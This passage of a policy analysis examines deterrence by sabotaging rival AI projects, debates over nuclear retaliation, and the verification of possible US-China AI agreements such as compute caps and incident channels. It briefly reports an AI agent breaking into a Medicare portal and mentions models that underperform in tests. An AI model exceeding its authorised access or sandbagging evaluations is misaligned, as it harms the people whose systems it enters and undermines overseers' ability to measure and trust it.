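How long a setback lasts depends on how fast the victim can replace its chips. Suppose a country's computing capacity doubles every year, and an attack destroys 90 percent of it without affecting the supply of new chips. If the new chips arrive on the original schedule, the country regains its old capacity in about 11 months. Even if the attack destroyed everything, recovery would take a year. The delay in reaching higher levels of capacity is shorter. After the 90 percent loss, the country would reach four times its original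 capacity about three and a half months later than it would have without the attack.

An attack on the chip supply could have a much longer effect. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could stop deliveries of top AI hardware for months or even years, because the supply chains are easily disrupted. But most advanced AI chips come from TSMC, so an attack on its factories would harm many countries besides the one building superintelligence.

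Whether the threat of delay deters a state depends on what the state stands to lose. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state loses its programme whether it halts the programme itself or a rival sabotages it, so it may see little reason not to try. Suppose a government values a successful bid at 100 and would spend 5 on the project. If failure would lose it only that money, the bid is worth making unless sabotage has more than a 95 percent chance of stopping it. If rivals inflicted a further 100 of harm whenever they stopped a project, a chance of about 48 percent would be enough to deter the government.

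This is why MIRI's essay predicts that MAIM would depend on punishment as well as denial. A high chance of failure may not deter a state from pursuing such a large prize, so the threat would have to extend to other targets or to a wider war. Abecassis allows that cautious leaders might give up at a much lower chance of failure than the arithmetic implies, especially if failure could mean war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping superintelligence altogether. A state that expected sabotage would have to spend more on protection, which would slow its research. It might also choose safer methods if rivals tied their threats to the most dangerous ones. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would at least learn that its intentions were hostile. These benefits are real but smaller than the original promise that no state would make a bid. Rivals that can only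 delay a project would also have to keep attacking it, and each attack could widen the conflict.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear retaliation

The threat of sabotage is more believable if allowing a rival to build superintelligence looks worse than a war. That depends largely on whether a state with superintelligence could overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think it might, because AI systems that far surpassed human scientists could develop missile defences, drones and cyberweapons faster than anyone could counter them. They argue that the ability to keep making breakthroughs would matter more than any one weapon. The state's rivals would then lose the protection on which MAD depends.

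Delaney considers disabling a rival's nuclear arsenal difficult even for an early superintelligence. The attacker would have to disable nearly every weapon before its rival noticed and responded, and a government can keep its nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks. Delaney expects that dozens of warheads might remain usable. Mazarr argues more broadly that AI will improve unevenly and that its discoveries will take years to turn into tested and manufactured weapons, so no single moment would give one side absolute superiority.

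If Delaney and Mazarr are right, China could fall behind in AI and still be able to destroy American cities. It would then have less reason to risk a war over an American project, so its threat of sabotage would be harder to believe, but MAIM would also be less necessary. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, the threat would be more believable because China would be defending its survival. But the United States would also have more to gain from its project, so it would be harder to deter.

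Governments will act on what they believe about the danger of falling behind in AI, whether or not they are correct. Mazarr says most reports agree that Chinese experts see AI as a gradual competition and do not expect a sudden strategic defeat. Wildeford and Delaney think China might stay close behind by stealing American models. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a short lag could become a huge gap once AI systems do the research.

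Delaney roughly estimates the probability of the whole prediction, assuming the United States is in the lead. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If it does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three happen is therefore about 25 percent. These estimates are one researcher's judgements, but moderate doubt about each step can add up to serious doubt about the whole prediction.

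### Belief and escalation

Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state threatening sabotage can itself be deterred. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. American nuclear weapons thus protect data centres in the United States, just as Chinese nuclear weapons protect China if it falls behind in AI.

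They add that governments now regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as unthinkable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand the stakes, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now* (Balents, 2026) reports that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, in retaliation for a US–Israeli campaign against Iran. This suggests that data centres are no longer off limits in wartime. It is much weaker evidence about whether a nuclear power would attack another in peacetime to stop a training run, and the data centres were in two countries that were not the main parties to the war.

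Hendrycks and colleagues propose keeping a conflict limited with an escalation ladder that starts with small, covert acts and leads to open attacks only if the rival persists. Each step would give the rival a chance to stop. In the later essay, Hendrycks and Khoja say that the early steps can signal that a state has crossed a line.

This is hard to reconcile with Hendrycks and Khoja's answer on attribution. Wildeford and Delaney objected that attacks involving AI could be hard to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody learns who was responsible. The threat of damage can deter in this way, but a warning works only if the recipient recognizes it as a warning and knows who sent it. A developer might mistake covert sabotage for an equipment fault. Or the United States might blame China for sabotage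 by Russia, which Delaney thinks may have more reason to attack because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

An open attack would show who launched it but could frighten the victim into a larger response. Delaney notes that China seems to have no long-range missiles that the United States would know to be non-nuclear, so the United States could mistake a conventional strike on a data centre for the start of a nuclear one.

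The target could also refuse to stay vulnerable. Wildeford and Delaney describe a policy in which the United States would protect and conceal its AI projects and threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without close coordination. If covert methods stopped working against protected projects, a rival would have to give up sabotage or use more violent methods.

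RAND's researchers prefer a milder version of this approach. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, while dispersing, concealing and protecting their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for a more resilient AI industry and better defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to slow AI down. These measures would reduce what an attack could achieve, so a frightened government would have less reason to launch one. But concealing and dispersing chips also makes them harder to count, which would make a later AI treaty harder to verify.

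### Whether verification calms fears or supplies targets

Better monitoring would help most by reducing false alarms. In the earlier example, only 16 percent of warnings were correct. If inspections cut the rate of false reports from 10 to 1 percent and agencies still noticed 90 percent of real bids, that share would rise to about 65 percent. Better monitoring would also let a government check that a rival had stopped, which it needs to know before it calls off its threats. Delaney thinks that a MAIM standoff could not last for years without verification, because each side would fear a secret breakout by the other.

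But the same monitoring could help a government plan an attack. MAIM makes the transparency–security trade-off worse than an ordinary treaty does, because each side openly says it may sabotage what it is inspecting. A list of large data centres would reveal little that satellites could not, but inspectors inside them might learn which equipment was hardest to replace. Inspectors would also learn about sites that intelligence agencies had missed.

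The United States and Russia accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their missiles were. They could do so partly because enough weapons would have survived an attack for either country to retaliate. MAIM offers no such protection and requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. Delaney lists policies that would suit MAIM, including placing data centres far from cities and military bases, and forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see what is happening. Weaker security would also make it easier for others, including criminals, to steal the models.

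Recomputation would expose less than ordinary inspections, but inspectors would still need equipment inside the data centre, and the owner would have to be sure that nobody could use that equipment for sabotage.

The two sides would also have to agree to inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis considers this circular because the threat is credible only if a state can see when its rival has crossed the line, and it may need inspections to see that. A state could instead threaten something unrelated to AI, but its rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

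Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can start with espionage and develop into agreed verification. This could work while frontier projects are large and poorly protected, because spies could learn enough to make the first threats credible. Espionage would become harder if developers needed fewer chips or improved their security, so governments would have to agree on inspections before that happened.

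## Proposed limits tested against the conditions

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, but they have so far not agreed to inspections. More ambitious agreements could require them to declare large training runs, cap training compute, cap what models can do or how much research AI carries out, or limit military uses. Each type of agreement requires governments to find out different things about their rival, so each depends on the six conditions to a different extent.

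### Notice of incidents

The channel came out of trade talks in New York between US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, described in Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). American officials proposed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue between the two countries, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi endorsed the plan in Washington a few days later.

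The two governments described the agreement differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese text described an "AI Dialogue" that would meet "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

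Both governments mean the same technology, so their different names for it matter less than the missing details. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

The channel's usefulness could depend on what counts as an incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the governments would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's, because OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient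 records.

Lonergan argues that the dialogue and channel are confidence-building measures, not arms control. They don't restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and they have no means of verification or enforcement. Confidence-building measures are voluntary, non-binding steps that help rivals communicate and understand each other better, and they can reduce the risk that an accident leads to a conflict.

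The two countries' armed forces already have a similar arrangement at sea. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that officers met in November 2026 to review how both sides had followed their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. They had also met in Hawaii in May. Such contacts can evidently continue despite disputes over Taiwan and chips. But both crews know when their ships nearly collide, whereas a government may not know that a foreign AI agent has entered its network.

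A government would violate a rule requiring notice by staying silent, and the other government could detect this only if it had discovered the incident itself. It would also have trouble checking a claim that a break-in was an accident. In an article quoted by The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche writes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack. The sender could hand over the agent's logs, but these might reveal how the agent worked and what it had found. The channel is fairly safe to use because each government chooses what to disclose, but this also limits what the other can verify.

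Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI's safety risks at the summit on 19 November. After the summit, Bessent announced its most specific result, an understanding about military decisions. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next AI dialogue would take place on the 27th, but neither government appears to have announced a result.

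### Advance declaration of large training runs

Under a declaration agreement, states would share information before anything had gone wrong. A developer planning a run above, say, 10²⁶ FLOP would tell its government, which would pass on the location, start date and expected compute. In a comparable 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range missile. Satellites could detect an undeclared launch within minutes, but not the start of a training run in a data centre.

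A declaration would still give a rival government something to check. Suppose a company declares a 10²⁶ FLOP run on 50,000 of the accelerators in the earlier examples. The run should take about 58 days and draw roughly 75 MW. If the site drew that much power for four months, the rival government could ask what else the chips had been doing. The company might have a good answer, such as serving customers after the run, and inspectors could test it by recomputing a sample of the work.

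This kind of agreement needs a reasonably complete count of chips if governments want to rule out undeclared runs, but it doesn't need an accurate measure of capability. Without a chip count, governments could verify that declared runs were as described but would have to rely on intelligence agencies to find undeclared ones. A rule making each state answer for its companies would solve most identification problems on its own territory.

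The main drawback is the loss of commercial and strategic secrecy, because declarations would reveal how large a developer's next model was and roughly when it would be ready. A developer that was behind might learn more from this than the leader would, since the leader's plans would show what scale to aim for. But companies publicise many of these facts eventually, and a declaration by itself does not expose the model's weights. Two governments could begin with declarations alone and add monitoring inside data centres once engineers had shown that it was safe.

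The November agenda was about a later stage of development. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) proposes that China and the United States next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Requirements at that stage would be useful for public products, but they would tell a government nothing about a model that its developer trained and never released. A duty to declare training runs would cover those models too.

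### A cap on training compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor runs above 10²². The 10²⁴ limit is well below the compute needed to train the most powerful systems of 2024. One thousand of the example accelerators would reach it in 29 days.

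A limit this low leaves room for mistakes. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP with the methods available when the agreement begins. As methods improve, a permitted run will eventually produce an equally capable model. The table shows how long that would take under two possible limits.

| Efficiency gain per year | Limit of 10²⁵ FLOP | Limit of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
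| 6× | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 50× | 0.6 years | 1.2 years |

The lower limit doubles the time at every rate of progress. The extra time matters especially if one state is secretly improving its methods, because nobody else would know that the limit needed lowering.

If the lower limit is far below the danger level, inspectors can also concentrate on large violations, because missing a small one would pose little danger. To hide a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a year's work on 200,000 declared chips, the owner would have to falsify about 4 percent of the records, and 75 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. Hiding a 10²⁴ FLOP run would require falsifying only 0.04 percent, so inspectors would need about 7,600 checks for the same chance.

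A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would also leave no innocent explanation for large training runs, because no permitted run could occupy 10,000 chips for more than three days. If inspectors found that many chips training one model for a month, they could rule out a slight miscalculation by the company.

These advantages depend on knowing where the chips are. If methods improved sixfold each year, after two years 10,000 hidden chips could produce the dangerous model in about eight days. Lowering the legal limit would not slow this hidden training. *The Closing Window* therefore adds chip tracking and other controls to its threshold. Each addition makes the cap harder to evade but gives inspectors more to check.

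The monitoring threshold alone could be a heavy burden. Ten of the example chips would reach 10²² FLOP in 29 days while drawing about 15 kW, so inspectors could not expect to find every such run from outside. They would depend on chip registers and on reports from universities, small companies and cloud providers, many of which would have nothing to do with frontier AI.

Civilian users would also lose the benefits of larger models. On Ho and colleagues' scale, cutting training compute from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP lowers a model's capability by about 0.77, which is more than the 0.56 difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train replacements at the same scale. Better methods would gradually make up the difference unless the agreement restricted those too. Someone who expects superintelligence to endanger everyone may think this loss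 worth accepting, but a government that considers the danger remote would see a large economic loss that it had to accept before the danger became obvious.

### A cap on capability or on AI-run research

Limiting what a model can do seems fairer to civilian users, because developers could train models of any size that stayed below the ceiling, but inspectors would have to measure the capability. GPT-6 Astra's score on one set of puzzles rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent with different supporting software, so an 80 percent ceiling would have permitted or forbidden the same model depending on which software inspectors used. They would have to agree on the software, the computing budget for each answer and how to handle a model that performed worse in tests than in ordinary use. The owner would also have to show them its best unreleased model.

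Some Chinese experts would restrict particular abilities. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said restrictions should target systems able to exceed their design limits or change their goals autonomously. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that he opposed restricting AI development in general. His approach would leave most commercial AI unrestricted, but inspectors would need a reliable test of whether a model could change its own goals. That is harder to establish than the size of a training run.

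A separate limit could apply to research carried out by AI. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter calling for pacing tools, is evidence that some leading figures at the AI developers want the option of slowing down. But supporting the development of these tools does not commit anyone to a particular limit, and Chinese developers would also have to accept any limit.

A limit on the share of working time that AI systems spend on AI research would be difficult to verify because research can resemble other programming. A model correcting a company's billing software would be doing ordinary work, while one correcting software used to train AI might be doing research. Suppose the limit were 10 percent and inspectors misclassified 5 percent of jobs in each category. A developer exactly at the limit would then appear to be using 14 percent of the time for research. Inspectors could correct for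 a known error rate, but not easily for a developer that presented its research as ordinary programming.

Inspectors would also have to read the work, or trust a computer to read it for them. The records could contain the developer's most valuable ideas, which are much more sensitive than a chip count. A research result can also be short enough to leave the building before anyone has classified the job that produced it. Of the proposed limits on AI development, this one would satisfy the conditions least well, even though it may address the fastest route to a decisive lead.

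At the same forum, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said that AI systems had already begun to help improve their successors, though he did not favour slowing development. He and the American developers may therefore agree that this is happening but disagree about whether to restrict it.

### Limits on military uses

Trump and Xi have already expressed support for a limit on military uses of AI, according to the American government. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both this and the account from China's state news agency, in which Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control.

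China's account is less specific. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would extend that principle to many more operations, but China has not publicly confirmed that it agreed to this.

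Neither the US nor China has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They would first have to define "major military action" and decide how much a human must do. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. If software proposed 300 targets in an hour and one officer approved them all, the officer would have 12 seconds for each. That might satisfy the wording of a rule while leaving most of the judgment to the software.

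An observer would usually see the same missile or drone whether a person or a program had chosen its target. A reaction too fast for any human might suggest autonomy, but a commander could have authorised it beforehand. To find out more, inspectors would need access to command software and records, which no army wants a rival to study. CSET suggests examining only the subsystems that AI must not control. This would reveal less, but it works best for a defined function in a particular machine.

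Once a state's armed forces have acted, identifying the state is comparatively easy, but proving that AI made the forbidden decision is hard, and the harm has already happened. The promise may still have some value because commanders have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons. That shared interest would weaken if either army believed its rival was gaining an advantage by letting machines decide faster.

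### Whether the governments want a limit

Both governments support talks, but their public positions favour continued competition. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. According to TechRadar, Bessent argued in November that American laboratories had to keep their technological advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. Lonergan notes that China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

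The United States can also restrict China without accepting a limit itself. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened rules on renting advanced chips abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. A mutual cap on compute would require both governments to discuss how many chips each may have and use. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a republished blog post, says that the American trade representative kept chip controls off the September agenda. If so, the governments are avoiding the subject that matters most for a compute cap.

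On 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, though China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). He was answering a reporter who had asked whether the bilateral mechanism reflected the American preference for narrow cooperation on safety. His reply leaves room for a bilateral warning system but gives little indication of whether China would accept a cap that applied mainly to the two leading countries.

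NIPP expected China to favour slowing everyone down because it is behind. The reaction in Hong Kong does not fit that prediction well. Gao said development matters most. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, objected to letting powerful people with their own interests set the pace. He would instead treat AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. Both spoke as experts rather than for their government, but a country that hopes to catch up may dislike a freeze that preserves the leader's advantage.

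The American sceptics have doubts about a treaty rather than about talks. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the current relationship can support. China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which he thinks complicates cooperation. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump can approve talks more easily because he is confident in the American lead. The same confidence would make it harder to persuade Trump to accept a compute cap, because he would expect the United States to give up more than China.

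The ratings below are judgments about an agreement between the United States and China as of late 2026. "Not needed" means the agreement could work without meeting that condition.

| Agreement | Observable capability | Verifiable stockpile | Identifiable violator | Safe monitoring | Detection in time | Shared interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | Not needed, but victims may miss the incident | Not needed | Often only with the operator's help | Mostly, since each side chooses what to share | Doubtful | Yes, though the terms are undefined |
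| Declaration of large training runs | Not needed | Partly; hidden chips remain a problem | Mostly, if states answer for companies | Yes for declarations; unproven for checks inside data centres | Partly; better at declared sites | Possible, but untested |
| Compute cap at 10²⁴ FLOP | Partly; the link to compute weakens over time | Partly; hidden chips matter more | Mostly, for runs at home | Unproven | Possible at declared sites; doubtful at hidden ones | No sign of it |
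| Cap on capability or AI-run research | Poor | Of little help | Mostly at declared developers; poor elsewhere | Poor | Poor | No sign of it |
| Limits on military uses | Poor | Of little help | The state, usually; the machine's role, rarely | Poor | Usually only after the harm | Yes in general terms |
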